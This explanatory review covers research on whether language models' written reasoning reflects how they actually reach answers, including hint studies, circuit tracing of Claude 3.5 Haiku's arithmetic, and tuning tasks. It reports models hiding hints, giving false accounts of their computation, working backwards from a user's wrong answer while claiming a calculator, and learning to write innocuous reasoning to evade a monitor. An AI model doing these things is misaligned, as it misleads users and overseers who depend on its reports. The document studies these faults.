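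The comparison is confounded because the corrupted steps were wrong numbers in school arithmetic but wrong statements in the other two sets. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations on Gemma. Wrong statements in school arithmetic carried through to the answer only 6.5 per cent of the time, and wrong numbers in hard arithmetic 64.5 per cent. Among the exam questions, which share one format, the rate ranged from 7.5 per cent for high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent for obscure global facts. The 40.9 per cent for hard reasoning is probably too high, because two people who checked a sample found that an automatic rule had marked some correct answers as wrong. In their random sample, the three rates kept the same order, at 0, 15 and 24 per cent.

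These results show that the text can control the answer, but they don't quite show that the model uses the text to reason. One type of corruption asserted that the answer was clearly some wrong option, and a model that goes along with this may only be deferring to a confident statement. The arithmetic cases are better evidence because the false number has to pass through further steps to affect the result.

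Anthropic's team found that models left hints unmentioned more often on harder questions. This seems to conflict with Jia and Mu, but the studies measure different conditions. A model needs more help on a hard question, and its own written steps, a hint, or both can provide it. The text may then influence the answer more and also omit more. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar split. Models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly where they had a strong initial belief, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common where the belief was weak. Reasoning that makes no difference to the answer is therefore a separate fault from reasoning that misdescribes the answer's causes, even though researchers often use the first as a sign of the second.

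### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether five small models already had an answer internally before they began reasoning. The models were given tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the models' internal activity at that colon, before the models had written anything.

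The activity at a given layer is a long list of numbers, x. The researchers averaged x over 500 training examples, separately for those on which the model went on to answer yes and those on which it answered no, and took the difference:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question, they measured how closely x points in the direction of w and used this to predict the answer. They scored the predictions by the probability that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five:

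| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Prediction score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Across all five models, logical deduction was the hardest task to predict, with scores from 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also helped most on this task, so the models seem to have worked out much of the answer to these problems while writing.

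A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even if the answer is predictable beforehand. Similarly, we can predict what a competent accountant will get for a sum, but she may still need the working to get it. On the sports task, Gemma 2 9B's answers were highly predictable before it wrote anything, but 52 per cent of a sample of correct answers changed when Cox and colleagues replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, however, removing the reasoning changed at most a fifth of the answers.

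The researchers then tried to change the answer by adding a multiple of w to the model's activity at every token as it wrote, x + αw, with α positive to push towards yes and negative to push towards no. This often reversed correct answers, and did so more reliably than a push of equal size in a random direction. The reasoning changed in two main ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise. For example, when pushed towards finding a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw plausible, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Sometimes it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

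The second pattern is strong evidence against causal dependence in those cases, because the written premises supported the opposite answer. The Messi case is less clear. The push may have produced the premise and the answer separately, or produced the premise, which then produced the answer. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that they were still pushing when the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have bypassed any earlier commitment. When they repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, they could predict the answer to some extent but had little success changing it.

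### Which steps matter

The experiments with hints and pushes all interfere with the model. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead measured each step of reasoning that a model had written undisturbed. They stopped the text at a given point, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. Doing this before and after a step gives the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

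A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question and the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability of reaching the original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is the probability of reaching it after the model has also written a.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice writes, in similar words, that it may have made an error. The first sentence concerns the set-up of the problem, and the probability doesn't change. The second concerns the coordinates of point A, where the model finds a wrong sign, and the probability rises from about 52 to 94 per cent. Only 1.8 per cent of steps in the main test set reliably shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

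Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out these consequential steps by reading the text. The best judge without special training scored one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Trained judges reached about half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 per cent on solutions with right ones. A reader who follows every line of a correct solution therefore still usually can't tell which lines led the model to its answer.

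They also used the measure to test the effect of a planted hint. A small model judged 100 personal anecdotes whose readers had strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 per cent of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step. When given a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95 per cent of the time, and only 15 per cent of its responses contained a consequential step. This measure does not depend on whether a response mentions the hint, because a response can report the hint openly and still contain no consequential steps.

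But a step with zero advantage may still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a logical expression. A strong model will get the right result from any point in its working, so no step raises the probability of success, even though a wrong value for one part of the expression could have made the result wrong. The model's later attempts all include some equivalent step. The same caution applies to their finding that longer thinking helped mainly by producing more solutions whose probability of success was high from the first step. They describe these problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". But that probability comes from letting the model write out its reasoning, so it shows that the model was going to succeed but not that it could have done so without writing.

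Measures of information flow have the same limitation. Q now stands for the whole prompt, R for the reasoning and A for the answer. H measures uncertainty, and I measures how much one variable reveals about another.

- The reasoning is sufficient if it settles the answer by itself: H(A | R) = 0.
- It is complete if the prompt reveals nothing more about the answer once one has the reasoning: I(A; Q | R) = 0.
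- It is necessary to the extent that, for a given prompt, different reasoning goes with different answers: I(A; R | Q) > 0.

If a model always gives the same answer to a question, the third quantity is zero, even if the model works out the answer in writing every time. A text that ends "so the answer is C" can also be sufficient and complete in this sense even if the model chose C because of a hint that the text never mentions. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of completeness, which requires the text to disclose the hint.

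### Answers with two sufficient causes

On causal accounts of basing, a belief rests on a reason only if the reason causes or sustains it. We can ask whether a model's written reasons cause or sustain its answer without deciding whether models have beliefs. When an answer comes straight from a hint, the case resembles Lehrer's lawyer, with the hint in place of the tarot cards. The answer does not rest on the written argument, which is at best a rationalisation.

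If the hint leads the model to write an argument, and the argument leads to the answer, the answer rests on the argument. McCain's test for basing counts only direct causes, and here the hint is an indirect cause. People do the same when they want something to be true, look for arguments, and are sincerely persuaded by what they find. Their account of why they believe it is correct but incomplete.

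Harder cases arise when either of two causes would have been enough. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that has to find the square root of 144. It may remember that 12 × 12 = 144, and it may also apply a method for finding roots. They expect such redundancy to be common, because a network computes many things in parallel and a written argument can follow only one line. If a researcher deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the reasoning and the model still answers 12, there are at least three possible histories:

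1. The written step produced the original answer, and memory took over only when the step was gone.
2. The step and the memory both contributed to the original answer.
3. Memory produced the answer, and the step never did anything.

The text is faithful in the first case, incomplete in the second and a rationalisation in the third, but the deletion test gives the same result in all three. Research on language models has found the first pattern inside networks, where blocking one pathway can activate another. So if the answer stays the same when the reasoning is deleted, the reasoning was not necessary, but it may still have contributed to the answer.

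McCain's test requires the opposite experiment, which keeps the written reasons and removes every other direct cause. A model's memory of 12 × 12 is hard to delete, but giving the model false reasoning comes close, because it sets the text against the other causes of the model's answer. Cox and colleagues found that their models hardly needed their reasoning on the anachronism task, yet every model changed more than half of its answers when the researchers substituted reasoning that implied the opposite. The text could therefore decide the answer, even though the models would have given the same answer without it.

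Swain's counterfactual account treats that power as enough, because it counts a belief as based on any reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been missing. The written calculation of the square root would very probably have led to 12 if the model had not remembered the answer, so the answer would count as based on the calculation even in the third history. By this standard, nearly every correct chain of thought on an easy question is a basis for its answer. That is far too generous for an account of faithfulness, because someone who asks why the model answered 12 wants to know what happened, and in the third history the model remembered the answer. The causal account handles this case better, as it did the lawyer's. Its drawback is that deleting text cannot show which history is the true one. Researchers have to trace the computation inside the network to find out, as some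 have done with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Training for faithfulness

Training a model to use its reasoning more does not reliably make the reasoning more faithful. Anthropic's team trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct results. They expected the model to leave less out of its chain of thought as it came to need it more. The rate at which it mentioned hints at first rose by a relative 63 per cent on one set of questions and 41 per cent on another, but then levelled off at 28 and 20 per cent respectively.

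In a second experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. In the team's example, the question asks what raises the risk of cancer, and a model that follows a hint towards "fish" writes a long argument that fish raises the risk. The reward depended only on the answer, so the training did not favour text that explained where the answer came from.

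Training for reasoning did help in another comparison. Chua and Evans, cited by Barez and colleagues, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, mentioned them only 7 per cent of the time.

Methods that target faithfulness directly have done better, at least on the kinds of influence they were built for. Arcuschin and colleagues list several. In one, fine-tuning a model to mention the cues that affected it cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88 to 6 per cent. Chua and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer with and without a biasing cue, and the improvement carried over to eight biases not included in the training. Hase and Potts trained on reversed questions much like those in the X and Y experiment, which made a monitor reading the text 35 percentage points more accurate. A fourth method, which used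 no human labels, gained only 3.4 points.

The first two methods both aim to make the text match the inference. Fine-tuning a model to mention cues changes what it writes but leaves the cues' influence in place, while consistency training removes the influence, so there is no influence for the text to omit. A model that has learned to mention cues may mention one that made no difference to its answer. This would be a new kind of unfaithfulness, and the usual hint tests would miss it because they cover only answers that changed. Consistency training can remove only the influences that someone has thought to vary, or similar ones.

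Barez and colleagues doubt that training can close the gap completely. They cite Tanneru and colleagues, who penalised inconsistencies between answers and explanations with only partial success. On complex problems, the models gave plausible explanations that played no part in producing their answers. Barez and colleagues also cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which part of the reward depended on a monitor's assessment of the reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect.

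## Adding 36 and 59: a false self-report that is a sound argument

To find out whether a model's written steps produced its answer, researchers can also look inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to give 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach this method, but the researchers found that the model had added the numbers differently.

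### An estimate and a last digit

A feature is a pattern of internal activity with a recognisable meaning. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. At the same time, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the estimate with the last digit to get 95, the only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5.

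The last digit comes from something like a memorised table of one-digit sums. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explain why the network needs one. Suppose a feature receives an input u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second, and becomes active when f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) is above zero. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

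because both sides add up the same four inputs. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature is then also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the network needs intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a 6 with a 9.

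The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that are not about arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model has to supply the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998.

### How an attribution graph shows this

Nobody can read these paths directly off the network, because a single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated jobs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore work as follows:

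1. They train a replacement model to imitate a large part of the original network's processing. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a time.
2. For a given prompt, they add corrections for whatever the replacement model gets wrong. They also hold the original model's attention fixed, which is the mechanism that moves information from earlier words to later ones.
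3. They calculate how strongly each active feature s influences each later feature t. The influence is a(s) × w(s→t), where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection.
4. They remove the features and connections that contribute least to the output.

The resulting diagram is an attribution graph. For addition, the researchers also ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. These plots show fairly precisely what each feature responds to.

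Like LIME, this method explains one model with another, so the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by changing the activity of features in the original. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98 with high confidence. When they suppressed those for a number ending in 9, it output 91. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough sizes disrupted the estimate but did not change the last digit.

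The answer 98 does not by itself rule out carrying, since someone who misread 36 as 39 and carried the 1 would also get 98. The estimate of 92 is better evidence against carrying. It came from the rough sizes of the two numbers and stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed a last digit, whereas in the school method the tens digit depends on the sum of the ones.

The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are selected successes. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent, and nobody can interpret the corrections that make up the difference. A carrying mechanism could in principle be hidden in these corrections. But the researchers also traced the answer 95 in the conversation where the model gave its explanation,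 and found the same estimating and lookup features as before.

Barez and colleagues classify the model's report as "lossy, not false", meaning that it leaves out the shortcuts the model used. That fits the report's first step, because the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But the report also describes carrying a 1 and adding it to the 3 and the 5, and the graph contains no such step. On the available evidence, that part of the report is false, and adding the missing shortcuts would not make it true.

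The carrying story might be closer to the truth for other models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for each digit position in a wide range of language models, and showed that intervening on these circuits could change single digits of the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku learnt to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learnt to add through a separate process. If so, its report describes how people add rather than how the model does.

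### Why the false report proves the sum

The report is also an argument about numbers, and as an argument it is a proof. Written out in full, it goes like this:

36 + 59 = (30 + 6) + (50 + 9)
= (30 + 50) + (6 + 9)
= 80 + 15
= 80 + 10 + 5
= 95

Carrying the 1 means adding the 10 in 15 to the other tens. Anyone who can add single digits and understands place value can check every line.

A reader who checks the proof, and believes for that reason that the sum is 95, has a doxastically justified belief. She is like the juror who checked the lawyer's argument in Lehrer's example. No line of the proof is about Claude, so learning how Claude adds cannot weaken it.

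A reader who only skims the report and is impressed by its tone believes the answer because she trusts the model. That trust may be reasonable for two-digit sums if she knows the model usually gets them right, but then the explanation about carrying adds nothing to her justification.

The researchers asked the model how it got its answer, which was a request for an explanation of the output. If they had asked how to show that the sum is 95, the same steps would have been a correct reply.

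The model's claim that it carried the one would still mislead someone who wanted to know how it adds. Adding column by column works for numbers of any length, so someone who believed the claim would expect the model to add ten-digit numbers as dependably as two-digit ones. The model actually combines an estimate with a memorised last digit, which may not work as dependably for longer numbers.

A faithful report, roughly that the sum is near 92 and ends in 5, would have been less useful as a proof, because it settles the answer only if the estimate is off by less than 5. A reader could fill that gap, but only with a step missing from the report: the sum must lie between 90 and 100, since 35 + 55 is 90 and 40 + 60 is 100, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

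### The cosine and the suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4.

In the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4. The model was about to multiply by 5 and needed to get 4, so it divided 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. The graph could not show why the model had drawn on the user's answer, since that depends on attention.

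These steps are not faithful, because they present a number as the result of a calculation when the model worked it out backwards. They are also unsound. The cosine is about 0.755, or about 0.92 if the angle is in degrees, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the suggested answer as incorrect.

When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working consistently led to the new one. The working would reach the user's answer whether it was right or wrong, so Heckerman's likelihood ratio λ is about 1 and the agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. A user who treated the working as a second opinion would be counting his own answer twice, like someone who counts the Chernobyl news reports separately.

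On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model actually computed the square root of 64 as 8. It reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though sometimes with some second-guessing along the way, so its agreement with the user would be some evidence that the user was right.

When the user gave no hint about the cosine, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no calculator. The graph showed no sign of any real calculation, and the model seems to have guessed.

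The carrying story and the cosine working both misdescribe how the model got its answer, and in both cases the model already had the answer when it wrote the steps. Readers can still check for themselves that 6 + 9 is 15, as the carrying story says. But they have to take the 0.8 in the cosine working on trust or check it with a calculator, which will show that it is wrong. The cosine working therefore gives them no reason to believe the answer.

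### People misreport their reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in a 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people often have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

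Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that people often draw on common theories about why people act as they do, rather than observing the cause in themselves. This is close to what Lindsey and colleagues suggest about Claude's account of addition. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites later experiments in which people failed to notice when someone swapped the thing they had chosen for another.

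Other psychologists, including K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, are less pessimistic. *Latent Introspection* (2026) summarises their view that reports of what someone is attending to can be informative if collected at the time and under suitable conditions. By that standard, a child who says "carry the one" while adding on paper gives a fairly reliable report. An adult who answers 95 at once and explains afterwards gives a less reliable one, as did Claude, which answered before anyone asked for an explanation.

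### Is there a double standard?

If people cannot reliably say what moved them, it may seem unfair to demand that machines can. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make a version of this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Human brains are opaque too, yet we let a judge or a doctor explain a decision by what she believed and was trying to do. They argue that demanding more of algorithms is a double standard.

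Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in some situations. Maclure (2021) argues in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* that the limits of human minds do not excuse organisations that automate their decisions from explaining and justifying them.

The model's explanation that it carried the 1 is the kind that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, because it is short, gives reasons and leaves out the machinery. But it is false as an account of what the model did. Accepting less detail is therefore different from accepting less accuracy, and does not require it. Zerilli's later condition, that the factors cited must really have influenced the decision, rules this explanation out.

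A model's report is also far easier to test than a person's. Researchers can suppress a feature in a model and run the same sum again, which they cannot do with a person, so it is fair to ask for more evidence for a model's report than for a person's. But neither a person nor a model needs to describe its own thinking correctly to show that 36 + 59 is 95. A pupil who estimated the sum and then claimed to have carried the one would give her teacher the same proof.

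### Can models report what drives their choices?

Researchers have also tested whether models can describe themselves accurately. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two OpenAI models new preferences and asked the models to report them. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute i had a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

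score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ω₅x₅

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. They then estimated from new choices which weights the models were actually using, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute.

In a second round, they trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested whether this training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained into the models. The figures are correlations between the reported weights and the weights the models used, where 1 is perfect agreement.

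| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models scored near zero, so common sense about condos could not have produced the later reports. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in its weights before the second round and 55 per cent after it. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest such correlation found in people is about 0.80. On this task, the trained models described themselves about as well as people do, though other studies, including Nisbett and Wilson's, found people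 much less accurate.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains that training on the choices may also have stored a fact about the preferences, which the models later retrieved. Similarly, a person whose sister keeps telling her that she always picks the cheaper flat could repeat this when asked about herself. Her report would be accurate about her habits, but it would not tell us what decided her choice on the one occasion she took the expensive flat. The experiment tests reports about stable preferences, not reports about the steps of a single computation, which were wrong in the carrying example.

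Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, study something closer to single computations. In one task, the model Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". An explainer model had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. In another, the researchers took internal activity from a prompt such as "Rome is the capital of" and inserted it while the model was processing "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change, for example from France to Italy. The table shows how often the explainer got the whole prediction right.

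| Explainer | Removing the hint | Inserting other activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Before training, Qwen predicted a changed answer in only 8.6 per cent of the hint cases, although the researchers had made about half of the answers depend on the hint. This fits the planted-hint experiments, in which models often did not mention a hint that had changed their answer. Training made a large difference, and Qwen learnt to explain itself better than Llama learnt to explain Qwen.

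Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outsider lacks. Their third task, in which explainers described what activates particular features of Llama-3.1-8B, makes that less clear. The model scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, but two closely related models scored 77.0 and 77.1, so a similar internal structure may be enough to describe them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgements about language in which similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-report. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

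An accurate account is equally faithful whether it comes from the model itself or from a related model. Checking the account matters more than its source. Li and colleagues could train their explainers only because they had already run the experiments that supplied the right answers, and they say that more rigorous methods must always confirm such reports in high-stakes cases.

A stricter test looks for a causal link between an internal state and the report of it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers insert the activity pattern for a concept into a model and see whether it reports the concept, so they know what a correct report would be. Models sometimes pass, but not consistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an insertion and where in the text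 it reports the insertion occurred. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* objects that the models may only be detecting that something is odd, since they cannot reliably tell an altered internal state from an altered input. Either way, noticing an inserted pattern is much simpler than describing how one added two numbers.

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models for consistency between what they do and how they describe it. Such training can change either the description or the behavior. For 36 + 59, the model could learn to report its estimate and its lookup of the last digit, or it could learn to add by carrying. Both changes would make the report faithful, but only the second would keep the proof that the report now gives the reader.

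## Tuning software: right choices with wrong explanations, and the reverse

When Claude said it had carried the 1, it misdescribed how it had done the addition, but it gave a good argument for the sum. When a language model helps tune software, it explains problems in the software, such as why a program is slow or why a training run has gone wrong, and then chooses a change that should help. An engineer can check the explanation against measurements and the change by running the software again, so she can score the two separately.

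### Inference to the best explanation

A programmer can rarely see what is slowing a program down, so she infers a cause that would explain the symptoms. In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman named this pattern "inference to the best explanation", which philosophers also call abduction. The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes a passage in which he describes it as inferring that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis.

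On Harman's view, a scientist has to ask how well each hypothesis would explain the evidence before she can decide which to accept. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, points out that this reverses the order one might expect, in which she first accepts hypotheses and then uses them to explain things. For example, an astronomer infers that a star is moving away from us because this would best explain why its light is shifted towards red. The red-shift is then her reason to believe in the motion that explains it, a circularity Lipton calls benign.

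The "best" explanation could mean the likeliest, which is the one most probably true, or the loveliest, which is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The two can differ, as when someone says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", which is very likely true but explains almost nothing. Lipton thinks that "best" should mean loveliest, because advice to infer the likeliest hypothesis gives little help in finding it. He claims that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. They look for explanations that cover many phenomena, make precise predictions, describe a mechanism, unify different facts or simplify the overall picture.

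A lovely explanation also has to cite something that made a difference. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why women caught childbed fever more often in one of his hospital's two maternity wards than in the other. He could rule out any cause that was the same in both. Medical students examined women only in the ward with more fever, often straight after performing autopsies. Semmelweis had them disinfect their hands, and far fewer women there caught it.

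### When the better fit is less probable

Suppose a program that normally takes ten minutes takes fifteen one morning, and the programmer considers two hypotheses:

- A: two blocks of data keep pushing each other out of the cache, which is a small, fast memory in the processor. This would cause such a slowdown 90 per cent of the time, but it is rare, so she gives it a prior probability of 0.05.
- B: somebody else is running a large job on the same machine. This would cause such a slowdown only 30 per cent of the time, but it is common, so she gives it a prior probability of 0.4.

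By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true) multiplied by its prior:

A: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045
B: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

A fits the evidence three times as well as B, but B was eight times as probable to begin with, so B is now about 2.7 times as probable as A. If a second, independent measurement also favoured A by three to one, A would become slightly more probable than B, by 0.0405 to 0.036.

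The two priors add up to 0.45. Suppose the remaining 0.55 belongs to causes the programmer has not thought of, and that these would produce such a slowdown half the time. They then contribute 0.275 to the slowdown's total probability of 0.44, so B has a probability of 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27 per cent. B is the better of her two explanations but is still probably false. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation could lead us in this way to believe "the best of a bad lot". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), one repair is to accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough, but philosophers still lack a criterion for "good enough".

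We can accept all of this without choosing between Bayes and Lipton. In later work, Lipton proposed that people should use explanatory considerations to set their priors and likelihoods. For instance, A's prior might be low because A needs an unlucky arrangement of data. But someone who considers only how neatly an explanation accounts for the symptoms will ignore the prior and choose A.

### Two tuning tasks

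In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Camilo Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models make inferences of this kind and act on them. He mainly used Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each of ten rounds, the model read measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change from a fixed list and saw the result.

One task was compiler optimisation. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, and the programmer can add hints about how to do so. For ten small standard programs, the model chose from 12 hints, such as vectorisation, which makes the processor handle several numbers at once. It received only three measurements, including how often the processor failed to find data in its cache (a cache miss), and these reveal little about what goes on inside a processor.

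The other task was tuning hyperparameters, the settings for training a neural network, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The model tuned a small image classifier, choosing from 24 possible changes. Its measurements showed fairly directly how training was going. They included the loss, which measures the network's error, and the size of the gradients, which determine how the weights change.

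Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if it improved the outcome, whatever the model had said about it. He counted an explanation as grounded if the model's stated hypothesis matched the measured changes. For example, if the model said that a lower learning rate would stabilise training, the measures of stability had to improve.

| Task | Successful actions | Grounded explanations | Difference |
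|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimisation | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

In one compiler case, the model recommended vectorisation to reduce cache misses. The program ran up to 1.27 per cent faster, but the miss rate stayed between 22.17 and 22.18 per cent. Semmelweis's reasoning rules out the model's explanation, because something that was the same in the slow and fast versions cannot explain the difference between them. Chacón Sartori suspects the gain came from the way the processor fetches data in advance or runs instructions in parallel, but the model had no direct measurement of either.

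In one round of the training task, the model's explanation was correct. Switching to a different training method had made training unstable. The model then turned on gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradients, and the loss on images held back for testing rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori tentatively suggests that the model relies on its training text when the measurements are uninformative. Programmers have written advice about compilers for decades, so the model's choices are often good even when its explanation of them is wrong. When the measurements are informative, the model can diagnose the problem from them, but it still has to find a remedy, and the written advice on hyperparameters is less consistent.

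### How secure the gaps are

Chacón Sartori acknowledges several limits. The explanation scores could be off by 10 to 15 points, because a measurement can improve by coincidence and a real mechanism can fail to show up in the measurements taken. The tasks differ in how much the model could see, but also in how many changes it could choose from and how complicated their effects are. He didn't vary what the model could see within one task, so he claims only that the direction of the gap was associated with it. With two tasks, he can show that such a reversal is possible but not how common it is. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 61-point difference between the tasks runs from 33 to 91 points.

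The scoring may also have favoured the training task, because describing a visible symptom is easier than predicting an effect. The diagnosis of instability counted as grounded because it matched gradient measurements that the model had already seen. The explanation about the cache failed because a measurement did not change afterwards.

The compiler figure has a more serious problem. In an appendix, Chacón Sartori varies how many past rounds the model could see, and reports average action success on the compiler programs of 33.3 per cent at best and 20 per cent with the longest history. He does not explain how this fits with the 72 per cent in the main results. If 33 per cent were right, actions would have succeeded less often than explanations in both tasks. The gap in the training task is therefore more reliable than the gap in the compiler task.

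Other work suggests that the direction of such gaps depends on the model as well as the task. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, partly on tasks the models could do without outside tools such as a search engine. They asked each model which tools it would need, and separately recorded which tools it used. GPT-5 correctly said it needed none in 94 per cent of these tasks, but did without them in only 59 per cent. For GPT-4o, the figures on the same tasks were 24 and 46 per cent, so it did without tools more often than it said it could. These were judgements about tools rather than causal explanations.

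### Does a failed action show that it had no basis?

Chacón Sartori draws a much stronger conclusion from his results, arguing that the outputs of language models systematically lack a proper basing relation, a term he extends to the link between an explanation and an action. Correct actions occurred without correct explanations in the compiler task, and correct diagnoses did not lead to effective actions in the training task. He concludes that the explanations were not the reason for the actions in either task.

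If both success rates for the training task cover the same rounds, the explanation and the action were both right in at least 90 + 60 − 100 = 50 per cent of them. For the compiler task, the same calculation gives at least 13 per cent. The rates do not show whether the action depended on the explanation in any of those rounds.

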